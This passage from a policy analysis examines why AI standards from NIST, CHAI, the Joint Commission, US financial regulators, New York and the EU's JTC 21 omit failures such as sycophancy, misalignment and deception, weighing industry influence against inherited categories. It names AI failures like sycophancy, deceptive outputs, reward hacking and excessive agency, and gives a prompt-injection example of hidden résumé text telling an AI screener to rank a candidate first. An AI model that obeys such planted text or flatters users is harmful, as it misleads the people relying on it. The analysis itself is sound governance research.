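Industry coalitions, government agencies and private standards bodies convene AI standards, and companies can usually commit the most people and time. Patient, consumer and worker groups join some of the work, often with few people and sometimes without a vote. Public accounts of the work rarely mention AI safety researchers.

### How a risk enters a standard or drops out

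The convening body is the organisation that calls people together, sets the scope and controls the draft. The table shows what happens to sycophancy at each stage of a typical process.

| Step | Who usually decides | How sycophancy could drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | A legislature, an agency or the convening body itself | The mandate asks only for rules on bias |
| Scope statement | The convening body | It excludes chatbots that only answer questions |
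| Choice of participants | The convening body, through invitations, fees and membership rules | No participant has ever tested for it |
| First draft | Whoever writes it | The writer starts from a company policy that doesn't mention it |
| Comment | The drafters, who choose which comments to accept | A commenter asks for it and the drafters decline |
| Consensus or vote | Members with a say in the final text | One member objects, and the group settles for "accuracy" |
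| Revision | The convening body | The next version is years away |

A risk can be dropped at any step in writing a standard. If sycophancy had an 80 per cent chance of being kept at each of the seven steps, it would have about a 21 per cent chance of being kept through all of them. This calculation assumes that a dropped risk never returns, but in practice a commenter can restore something the first draft left out.

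How to get a risk covered can depend on which step removed it. NIST removed the wording on deception from its generative AI profile after the comment draft, whereas CHAI's scope statement excludes basic chatbots from its tests for agents. Someone who wants CHAI to test those chatbots for sycophancy would have to get the scope changed or ask for a separate document.

### CHAI and the Joint Commission

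Two private nonprofits, the Joint Commission and CHAI, published the main AI guidance for US hospitals without an order from any legislature. The Joint Commission (2025) announced the partnership in June 2025, and the two organisations published the guidance in September. The Joint Commission evaluates more than 23,000 health care organisations and programmes, so they were able to put a list of AI risks in front of most US hospitals in about three months.

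Clinicians started CHAI. Its founding partners include the hospital group Mass General Brigham, the health companies CVS and UnitedHealth, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google, according to Gizmodo's *Inside the AI Healthcare Coalition That the Trump Admin Hates*. By June 2025 it had 3,000 member organisations, including rural health systems, start-ups and patient advocates. It sets no limit on who can join, so an alignment research group could become a member.

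However, a long membership list is weak evidence of who has influence. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* reports that critics, including the venture capital firm a16z, thought people from Google, Microsoft and Mayo Clinic drove CHAI's leadership. They feared large companies would control which AI products reached the market. Because a16z invests in start-ups, it also had a commercial interest in the dispute.

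Much of the criticism was about CHAI's plan for a network of assurance labs to test health AI products. In June 2024, Republican lawmakers alleged that the FDA's partnership with CHAI would create a "clear conflict of interest" in standard-setting, as Aguilar (2024) reported for the health news site STAT. Later that year, four House Republicans asked the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to withdraw its support for the labs. In *Republicans want changes from HHS on AI assurance labs*, Fox quotes their warning of "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

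The conflict they described is real, because a company that helps write a test has an interest in one that its own product passes and a competitor's fails. CHAI later dropped the labs, and Troy Tazbaz, an FDA official, left its leadership.

The Trump administration went further in October 2025, when the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr, accused CHAI of trying to build a "regulatory cartel" and the deputy secretary, Jim O'Neill, said "They don't speak for us", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Tensions rise over health AI oversight and regulation*. CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, replied that CHAI brings stakeholders together and is not a regulator (OR Manager, 2025). He also pointed out that its members include start-ups and smaller providers, according to KFF Health News' *HHS Declares Coalition For Health AI Won't Squeeze Out The Startups* (2025).

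Anderson is right that CHAI cannot make binding rules. But a hospital that depends on Joint Commission accreditation may treat the guidance as more than advice, so it still matters who wrote it.

These critics were mainly worried about competition and conflicts of interest, not about risks that CHAI had overlooked. O'Neill proposed that AI companies instead talk directly to federal agencies, where "you don't pay dues to anyone" (Fierce Healthcare, *Deputy Secretary O’Neill talks radical transformation of government and AI*). That would help start-ups that can't afford the dues, but it wouldn't bring in patient groups or researchers who study sycophancy.

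### The Treasury's AI Executive Oversight Group

The Treasury-backed framework for financial firms came out of the AI Executive Oversight Group, which brought together a committee of federal and state financial regulators that the Treasury chairs and a council of financial firms and their trade associations. Both bodies exist to keep the financial system running through cyberattacks and other disruptions, which fits the Treasury's emphasis on security when it announced the results.

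More than 100 financial institutions took part. Regulators joined as partners, although some of the same agencies examine the banks. This overlap helps banks, which can adopt the framework with some confidence that their examiners will recognise the terms.

The Treasury's announcement credits regulators and financial firms but names no consumer group or AI safety research organisation. Some such organisations may have advised informally, and several of the regulators have a duty to protect customers. Still, the group seems to have had no dedicated representative for borrowers, even though a bank's AI assistant might give them a false reason for a loan refusal.

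The FSB, by contrast, published its draft practices for comment, which gave the campaign group Better Markets a chance to respond, but only after the FSB had drawn up its list of risks.

### New York City's hiring rules

New York's City Council passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and left the details to the city's consumer and worker protection department. The department published a first draft of its rules in September 2022 and a second that December, held a public hearing on each, and adopted the final version in April 2023. Anyone could comment on the drafts, and the department decided what to change.

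The definition of a covered tool changed in two ways between the first draft and the final rules, and one change narrowed it. The first draft covered a tool if the employer used its output to overrule or modify a conclusion that came from other factors, such as a recruiter's judgement, but the final rules dropped "modify".

Suppose a recruiter ranks an applicant seventh of 40, sees a low score from the tool and moves the applicant down to twelfth. The first draft would have covered the tool because its score modified the recruiter's conclusion. Under the final rules, the employer could argue that the score did not overrule that conclusion and was only one factor among several.

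The other change widened the definition to include some simpler tools. The first draft covered only models that a developer had refined with separate training and test data or with cross-validation, which means repeatedly testing a model on data held back from its training. The department removed that condition.

The industry lobbying that Gerchick and colleagues describe doesn't show who asked for "modify" to be removed. The widening also suggests that the department didn't simply accept whatever employers and vendors wanted.

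Neither change affected what an auditor has to look for. The Council had required a "bias audit" from the start, and its text allowed the audit to cover more than disparate impact. The department could therefore have considered having auditors check whether a tool's scores relate to the job, but its rules don't require this.

### The European committee for AI standards

Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing standards that spell out how to meet the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include hiring tools. Their joint committee, JTC 21, dates from 2021. Following the standards is voluntary, but once the European Commission approves a standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following it complies with the part of the Act that the standard covers.

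In February 2026 the European Commission explained the process to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

| Step | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Request for standards | The Commission, which issued one in 2023 and amended it in 2025 |
| Drafting | Experts in JTC 21's working groups, by consensus |
| Public enquiry | Anyone may comment through a national standards body |
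| Formal vote | The national standards bodies |
| Assessment | The Commission, which can refuse to cite the standard |
| Objection after citation | A member state or the European Parliament can object, and the Commission rules on it |

Seven Commission officials observe the committee's work but do not draft or vote. The Commission also reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found several problems, including with the level of detail in the technical requirements.

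This review is a safeguard, but the officials compare a standard with the Act and the Commission's own request. The Act doesn't name sycophancy, so a standard could leave it out and still pass. The Commission's checklist wouldn't prevent JTC 21 from including it, because the checklist calls for reproducible tests and the paired questions described earlier are easy to repeat.

### Influence before the vote

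National bodies hold the votes, so a company can gain influence through them long before a draft reaches the whole committee. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* reports that a multinational can join the national body in each country where it has a branch. Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations. One anonymous expert had seen people from seven countries voice much the same opinion, then realised that "they all have the same line manager".

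Heads of delegation have to present the position their national committee agreed on, which limits what they can do alone. But companies are strong in those committees too. Industry makes up more than half of the French and British committees, and only two of the 89 British members come from civil society. An officer on one national committee estimated that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the standards.

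Companies also benefit from the choice of first draft. More than a third of the standards under development closely resembled existing international ones, and corporate representatives had edited six of the seven international standards that listed an editor. Small firms have some influence too, since Small Business Standards, which represents them, leads the working group responsible for risk management.

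According to an expert active in both committees, large US technology companies pushed JTC 21 to use ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on managing AI that a Microsoft employee had edited. The Commission judged it unsuitable, partly because it defines risk as risk to the organisation, whereas the Act addresses risks to people's health, safety and rights. Under the standard's definition, a firm could have weighed harm to a job applicant against its own lost profit. The companies failed, but the dispute delayed the work on quality management by more than a year.

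### How many members come from industry?

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory compiled its own. It searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, then added others whom colleagues or conference pages described as members. Of the 143 people it found, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies (55 per cent in total). Another 23 (16 per cent) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9 per cent) from civil society.

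The method is limited because Corporate Europe Observatory could not confirm every membership. Consultants may also be more likely than civil servants to advertise their role, since mentioning the committee online can win them clients but gains a civil servant little. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect such a difference between groups.

The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) put the number of registered experts at more than 200. If there were exactly 200, the count missed 57 people. Companies and consultancies could make up anywhere from 39 per cent of the committee, if none of the 57 worked for them, to 68 per cent, if all did.

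In that response, the Commission accepted that industry was in the majority and called this a "functional feature" of technical standards. A year later, it told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. That figure came from a questionnaire that JTC 21's inclusiveness group launched in March 2025.

The two counts may differ because the membership changed, but they could also describe much the same committee. Without the 24 consultants, companies account for only 38 per cent of Corporate Europe Observatory's list. If consultants called themselves independent in the questionnaire, that could explain its majority from outside industry. Outsiders can't check this because the results are on CEN and CENELEC's internal platform. Consultants don't have to declare publicly whose interests they represent, so any count is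 uncertain.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, open the minutes and working documents to the public, and improve the balance of interests.

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry that September. The Commission had previously denied responsibility for how CEN and CENELEC work. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Anjinho found this difficult to reconcile with recent court rulings. The EU's Court of Justice has held that these standards form part of EU law and that the Commission must monitor their development in detail.

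The Commission replied that a standard has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites it, so the public's right to read the law does not extend to drafts and minutes. It added that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It also refused to extend the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups to standards work, saying they would shut out every company that provides AI systems.

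By April 2026, Anjinho was satisfied that the Commission had clarified how it monitors the work, but still not satisfied that the process was open enough. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) notes that the Court had ordered access to finished standards but had not decided whether the public should also see minutes and lists of participants.

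European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration and credited the Commission with taking concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable. She also encouraged the Commission to press those bodies for more transparency and suggested how.

The outcome clears the Commission of misconduct, but the records remain closed. Someone who reads a draft during the public enquiry can see that a risk is missing but can't find out whether an expert proposed including it, or who objected.

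### What it costs to take part

For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, using fairness in language models as their example. Several thought the standards work was unusually open in some respects, and one called it the most diverse standards process they had joined. But civil society, smaller firms and countries in the Global South were underrepresented, mainly because participating takes so much time and money.

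International standards typically take 18 to 36 months to develop, and one interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the procedures. Another said that large technology companies pay people to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. Over two years, that would be about 8,300 hours for someone paid by a company and 520 for a civil society expert. The 80 hours may be an exaggeration, but even at 40 the gap would be eightfold.

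Participants usually join through a national standards body that charges for membership, and they also pay for their own travel. The EU gives grants to four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, the environment and workers. The workers' organisation, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), receives about €366,000 a year on average to cover standards on every subject, including AI. The four organisations can join the discussions but have no vote.

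Confidentiality makes it harder for a small organisation to borrow expertise. CEN and CENELEC tell participants not to share working documents with outsiders, and their code of conduct forbids them to name other participants without consent. If a trade union's expert noticed that a draft on accuracy left out sycophancy, they couldn't send the clause to a researcher who has tested for it. An expert from another nonprofit waited nine months for access to the documents.

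ETUC and Small Business Standards set up JTC 21's inclusiveness group in 2023 to lower some of these barriers. The group's newsletter, ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), reaches about 500 subscribers, but it says every ongoing project is confidential and refers readers to their national standards body for details.

Wider participation can also disrupt a committee's work. Some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees complained that newcomers who could attend only some meetings reopened questions the group had nearly settled. Even companies that can afford to take part may not. Interviewees described OpenAI and several other developers of advanced AI as largely absent from formal standards work, because they have no tradition of taking part and little incentive to learn the procedures. A committee can therefore include many technology companies and still lack people who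 have trained the newest models.

### The case for industry participation

Companies have information that standards drafters need. A hospital's software team can say whether its assistant adds the doctor's suspected diagnosis to every prompt, and a bank's engineers know which commands an agent can run without approval. A committee without such members might require a test that no hospital could run on the software it buys.

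Hospitals and banks would probably ignore a voluntary rule like that, or produce paperwork to satisfy it. Roberts and Ziosi found that few organisations adopt international AI standards as it is, partly because they have to divide their attention among so many overlapping documents. The Commission makes a similar argument for JTC 21, where companies will be the main users of the finished standards.

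"Industry" also covers groups that want different things. Hospitals would benefit from a rule that made vendors report how often a model gives in to a user's wrong belief. Vendors would have to pay for the test and might lose sales over the result. Hospitals and vendors both belong to CHAI, and a count of industry members would group them together.

Standards bodies need companies' knowledge, which is a good reason to include companies in the discussion but a weaker reason to let them dominate the national committees that decide how to vote. Europe's consumer and worker organisations already contribute to JTC 21 without a vote.

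## Which explanation of the omissions fits the evidence?

Categories inherited from older law and professional practice explain more of the omissions than anything else, but no single explanation fits every case. Researchers have documented a lot of industry influence on AI policy, but nobody has yet produced a record of a company asking drafters to remove any of the four failures from a standard.

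### Seven explanations and what they predict

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Industry influence | Drafts lose the risks that companies want removed, especially costly ones |
| Absence of alignment researchers | Documents name the failures when these researchers take part and omit them otherwise |
| Inherited categories | Drafters name failures that resemble something their sector already controls |
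| Demand for prior evidence | Drafters name the best-documented failures first |
| Split between developer and deployer | Rules for developers name failures that arise in training, and rules for hospitals, banks and employers don't |
| Difficulty of measurement | Drafters name the failures that are easiest to test |
| Slow drafting | Older documents omit the failures and newer ones name them |

More than one of these can be true of the same document.

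### Theories of how issues disappear

Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, call it a nondecision when a community's values, rules and power relations stop a grievance from becoming an open issue. In their example, school administrators in a small town had serious complaints but kept quiet because they knew that rural values dominated the town and that it settled everything by unanimous vote. Similarly, a hospital's software specialist on a standards committee could want a test for sycophancy but not propose it because they expected the vendors to object.

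Bachrach and Baratz distinguish a nondecision from a decision not to act. The US bank agencies made such a decision when they excluded generative and agentic AI, because they considered the technology and gave a reason. The hospital guidance from the Joint Commission and CHAI is a better candidate for a nondecision, since it doesn't mention sycophancy. But the omission doesn't show that anyone held back a complaint.

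Debnam's *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) objects that the concept of a nondecision mixes covert control with a more general bias in how a community works. This is a problem for anyone studying standards, because both leave the same gap. A vendor may have quietly discouraged discussion of a failure mode, or the people drafting the standard may have learned about risk from device safety and never thought of that failure mode.

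The argument in Bowker and Star's *Sorting Things Out* (1999) could explain such a gap without covert control. They argue that every category unavoidably favours one point of view and silences another. New classification systems also carry over practices from older ones, and cases that don't fit end up under "other". In one of their examples, once doctors had a category for AIDS, they could look back and recognise earlier cases that might have been AIDS.

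Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli studied what happens when interests openly conflict. *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (The Regulatory Review, 2011) summarises their surveys of more than 2,000 firms and over 200 interviews about three private bodies that set international rules for accounting and manufactured goods. Groups that learned about the agenda early and presented a united position tended to win. US interests therefore usually won in financial rules and European interests in product rules. The research compared countries rather than types of risk, but it suggests that a group with a good argument can still lose because it gets involved late or is divided.

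### How strong is the case for industry influence?

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence, so a weak rule is not capture if companies had no influence on it. The researchers held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in early 2024 and asked which channels of influence mattered most.

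| Channel | Interviews that identified it, of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Influence through academia | 10 |
| Withholding or selectively sharing information | 9 |
| Social or intellectual status | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |

Agenda-setting is the channel of industry influence most relevant to missing risks. One expert described companies holding workshops for policymakers that frame which AI harms are important. Another thought the stage before anyone drafts a law might matter most, because it determines what the draft looks like. Most of the experts worried that industry influence would produce weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using rules to affect competition. CHAI's critics, by contrast, worried mainly about competition.

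Even so, most interviewees did not think that companies had captured US policy on general-purpose AI. The sample was small and not random, and the researchers did not approach anyone who then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. They showed each expert a table of possible channels, which may have prompted some of the answers. The interviews also predate ten of the 13 sector documents compared earlier.

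Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for capture in news coverage instead. They found 249 instances of 27 patterns of capture in 100 articles about the EU AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits. The most common types were narratives such as "regulation stifles innovation" and violations or disputed readings of existing law. This is good evidence that companies resist regulation in general, but that gives them no particular reason to single out sycophancy for omission.

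The known cases of lobbying concern other subjects. Companies lobbied over which hiring tools New York's law would cover, and Google and Microsoft got the change they wanted on discrimination in the third draft of the EU Code. Model developers had private workshops with the Code's drafters, who still told them in the drafts to check for loss of human oversight. NIST's working group was open to anyone, but NIST dropped misalignment. If privileged access decided which risks were included, we would expect the Code to have dropped loss of oversight and NIST to have kept misalignment.

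Cost may explain the difference. Companies have reason to fight over wording that could expose them to lawsuits, but in 2024 they had little reason to spend money getting sycophancy removed from a standard.

Companies don't seem to overwhelm regulators with evidence either. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 US proposals and requests for information about AI. A comment of typical length contained about four citations if it came from a business and about nine if it came from a civil society group. The researchers found little support for the idea that public comments alone let companies capture regulators through an information advantage.

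They measured what people sent, however, not what the agencies did with it. They also cite Love's analysis of 854 federal rules, which found that about two thirds of the times an agency cited a comment, it made no related change to the binding text. A careful, well-referenced letter can therefore be cited without changing the rule.

### Would alignment researchers have made a difference?

NIST's profile is the best test of whether standards omit these failures because alignment researchers don't take part in the process. Alignment and safety organisations sent nine submissions on the draft, and MIRI asked for a separate misalignment category. NIST still dropped the wording on misalignment, so the researchers' absence can't explain that omission.

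Büthe and Mattli's findings suggest two reasons the letters weren't enough. NIST had organised its working group around four other subjects long before it asked for comments. The organisations also wanted different things, from a single misalignment category to six separate risks. The findings may not apply to NIST, though, because it is a public agency and Büthe and Mattli studied private bodies.

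Drafters can also name a failure without much help from alignment researchers, because they can learn the term by reading about it. The FSB and HSCC both define reward hacking, though neither is known for consulting these researchers.

A drafting body's staff may influence what a standard covers more than the people who send it comments. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) covers NIST's later request for advice on securing agents, which names specification gaming and misaligned objectives. The request came from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models. The center's staff may have brought the subject back, but by then researchers had also published much more evidence and agents had become more common.

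### Evidence, measurement and speed

If drafters named the best-documented failures first, they would have started with sycophancy in health care, not agentic overreach.

The demand for evidence explains the omissions in earlier documents better than those in later ones. NIST's profile and the hospital guidance came out before researchers had done most of the medical tests. By 2026 the evidence on sycophancy was much stronger, but the new documents still left out this failure mode.

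Difficulty of measurement has a similar problem as an explanation. Sycophancy is easy to test for with paired questions, yet no document names it. The FSB names reward hacking even though it considers how to measure agents' performance unsettled. Deceptive outputs fit this explanation better, because a tester first has to establish what information the system had.

Drafters may care more about whether their sector already measures a risk than about whether someone could measure it. Hiring regulators, for example, already measured selection rates.

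Slow drafting is a good explanation for the omissions in documents that predate generative AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) observes that organisations developed most AI risk standards for narrow systems, before general-purpose models arrived. But the Joint Commission and CHAI wrote their guidance quickly in 2025, when hospitals already had generative tools.

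The bank agencies knew about the newer systems too, since they excluded them by name and gave novelty as the reason. Ziosi and colleagues offer some support for that reason, because they find no stable scientific consensus on the most advanced systems. Rules based on one view of how agents fail could soon be wrong.

Novelty is therefore a documented cause, but it led the agencies to postpone covering generative AI as a whole, not just the four failures. The footnote also excluded hallucination and bias.

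### The gap between developers and deployers

Some evidence supports the split in responsibility as an explanation. The EU Code's drafts, which were for developers, came closer to naming misalignment than most rules for hospitals and employers do. The Joint Commission and CHAI also chose not to direct AI development, but they still named bias, which often arises in training.

Companies may also help create the split in responsibility. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues described efforts to shift requirements from developers of general-purpose models to deployers. Another described developers disclaiming responsibility when police or armed forces use language models. If a developer treats sycophancy in a hospital as the hospital's problem, and the hospital treats it as a fault in the model, neither will test for it. Industry influence and the split in responsibility would then be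 parts of the same cause.

### Why inherited categories fit best

In each sector, the new documents mostly name the same problems the old ones controlled, whether discrimination in hiring, harm to patients or errors in a bank's numerical models.

Inheritance also helps to explain why drafters treat the four failures differently. Agentic overreach and specification gaming resemble problems that security teams, hiring psychologists and bank validators had already dealt with. The older category closest to sycophancy is automation bias, which focuses on the user's behaviour rather than the system's, and NIST's edit shifted the focus in the same way.

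Many commenters encourage this habit, as SIIA did with its plan to fold NIST's list of risks into the main framework. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, most commenters on NIST's request about agents wanted NIST to extend existing frameworks. Extending them saves organisations work, but it also makes it easier to miss a risk that has no obvious place in them.

An old category can also hide evidence for a new one. Suppose a hospital receives 200 reports of AI errors in a year, and sycophancy caused 12 of them. The form offers only "inaccurate output", "biased output" and "other", so staff file all 12 under "inaccurate output". The next year, a drafter searches the reports, finds no cases of sycophancy and leaves it out of the new guidance. A reviewer who knew what to look for could find the 12 cases, much as doctors did with AIDS, but only if the hospital had kept the prompts.

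A weakness of this explanation is that almost any risk can be traced to an older one if one looks hard enough. Deceptive outputs could have been included as an extension of fraud, which banks have controlled for centuries, but they weren't. To test the explanation properly, a researcher would have to predict, before drafting starts, which new risks a sector's drafters will include.

### Why did prompt injection get named so quickly?

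In prompt injection, hostile text hijacks a model. For example, an applicant could hide the words "rank this candidate first" in white type on a résumé, and an AI screener might obey. The programmer Simon Willison named the attack in September 2022. Twenty-two months later, in July 2024, NIST approved a profile that included it under information security.

Sycophancy was hardly a newer discovery. MIRI's letter linked to a paper on it from October 2023, nine months before NIST finished the profile.

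Security professionals were already prepared to deal with prompt injection. OWASP, the software security organisation, put it first in its 2023 list of risks for language models. NIST's own security researchers covered it in a catalogue of attacks on AI in January 2024, so the drafters had a definition to borrow. Security teams also share public databases of software flaws, so an engineer at a bank can read about an attack on another company's assistant and check whether the bank's own is vulnerable.

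A doctor who notices an AI assistant giving in to their opinion has no comparable routine to follow. Public databases of AI incidents exist, but no profession is responsible for checking hospital software against them.

The way agentic overreach entered health care guidance supports this idea. The term "excessive agency" in HSCC's glossary comes from a later version of the OWASP list, which has no entry for sycophancy.

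But drafters have other reasons to include prompt injection. It involves an attacker, so they can name it without suggesting that the software itself deceives or flatters anyone. A successful attack is often obvious, while a flattering answer can look like good service. Prompt injection can also hurt the company that runs the system, and security firms can sell protection against it. Reward hacking appears in the FSB's report and HSCC's glossary, though it has no entry of its own on the OWASP list.

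The security profession therefore probably sped up the inclusion of failure modes in standards, but the comparison can't show by how much. Excessive agency is a more useful example than prompt injection because it doesn't require an attacker. Its path into HSCC's glossary suggests that a professional list can lead a standard to include a failure that comes from the system itself.

### What the records show and what they could settle

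The table separates what documents or witnesses establish from what remains a guess.

| Case | Documented | Inferred | Records that could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST removes misalignment and deception | The wording changed between April and July 2024, and NIST stated a general rule on evidence | The rule, or unease about attributing intentions to software, led to the change | Drafts from those months, with editors' notes |
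| Bank agencies exclude generative and agentic AI | They called the technology novel and rapidly evolving | A definition built for numerical models made exclusion easier | Internal drafts and correspondence with banks |
| Joint Commission and CHAI omit sycophancy | They did not intend to direct AI development | Nobody proposed including it | Drafts, minutes and a list of contributors |
| New York audits only for bias | The Council required a bias audit, and companies lobbied over which tools it covered | Drafters followed older discrimination law and did not consider a wider audit | The Council's drafting files and comments on the bill |
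| EU Code makes discrimination optional | Google and Microsoft had asked for this in identical wording | Their lobbying caused the change | Minutes of the developers' workshops |

In NIST's case, the date of the edit would be especially useful. If an editor cut the words before the first comment letter arrived, the letters can't have caused the cut. If the cut came later and matched a company's request, industry influence would become much more plausible. A margin note asking for evidence would suggest that NIST's own rule led to the cut. NIST has published its list of commenters, so a researcher could start by checking every letter for a request to delete the wording.

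Private bodies are harder to study. Büthe and Mattli relied on surveys and interviews because the organisations they examined have few duties to keep records. Even complete minutes wouldn't record a nondecision, since they can't include a proposal that nobody made. Researchers would have to ask participants what they had considered raising but didn't, and why.

NIST's request on agents already includes specification gaming and misaligned objectives, so it is possible to follow from the start whether they are kept. More than 930 organisations and individuals responded, including trade groups for banks and software companies, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Wallsten and Oh Lam put the number of substantive comments at over 80, few enough for one person to read. If NIST's eventual guidance keeps prompt injection but drops misaligned objectives, a researcher can check those comments to see whether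 anyone asked for that.
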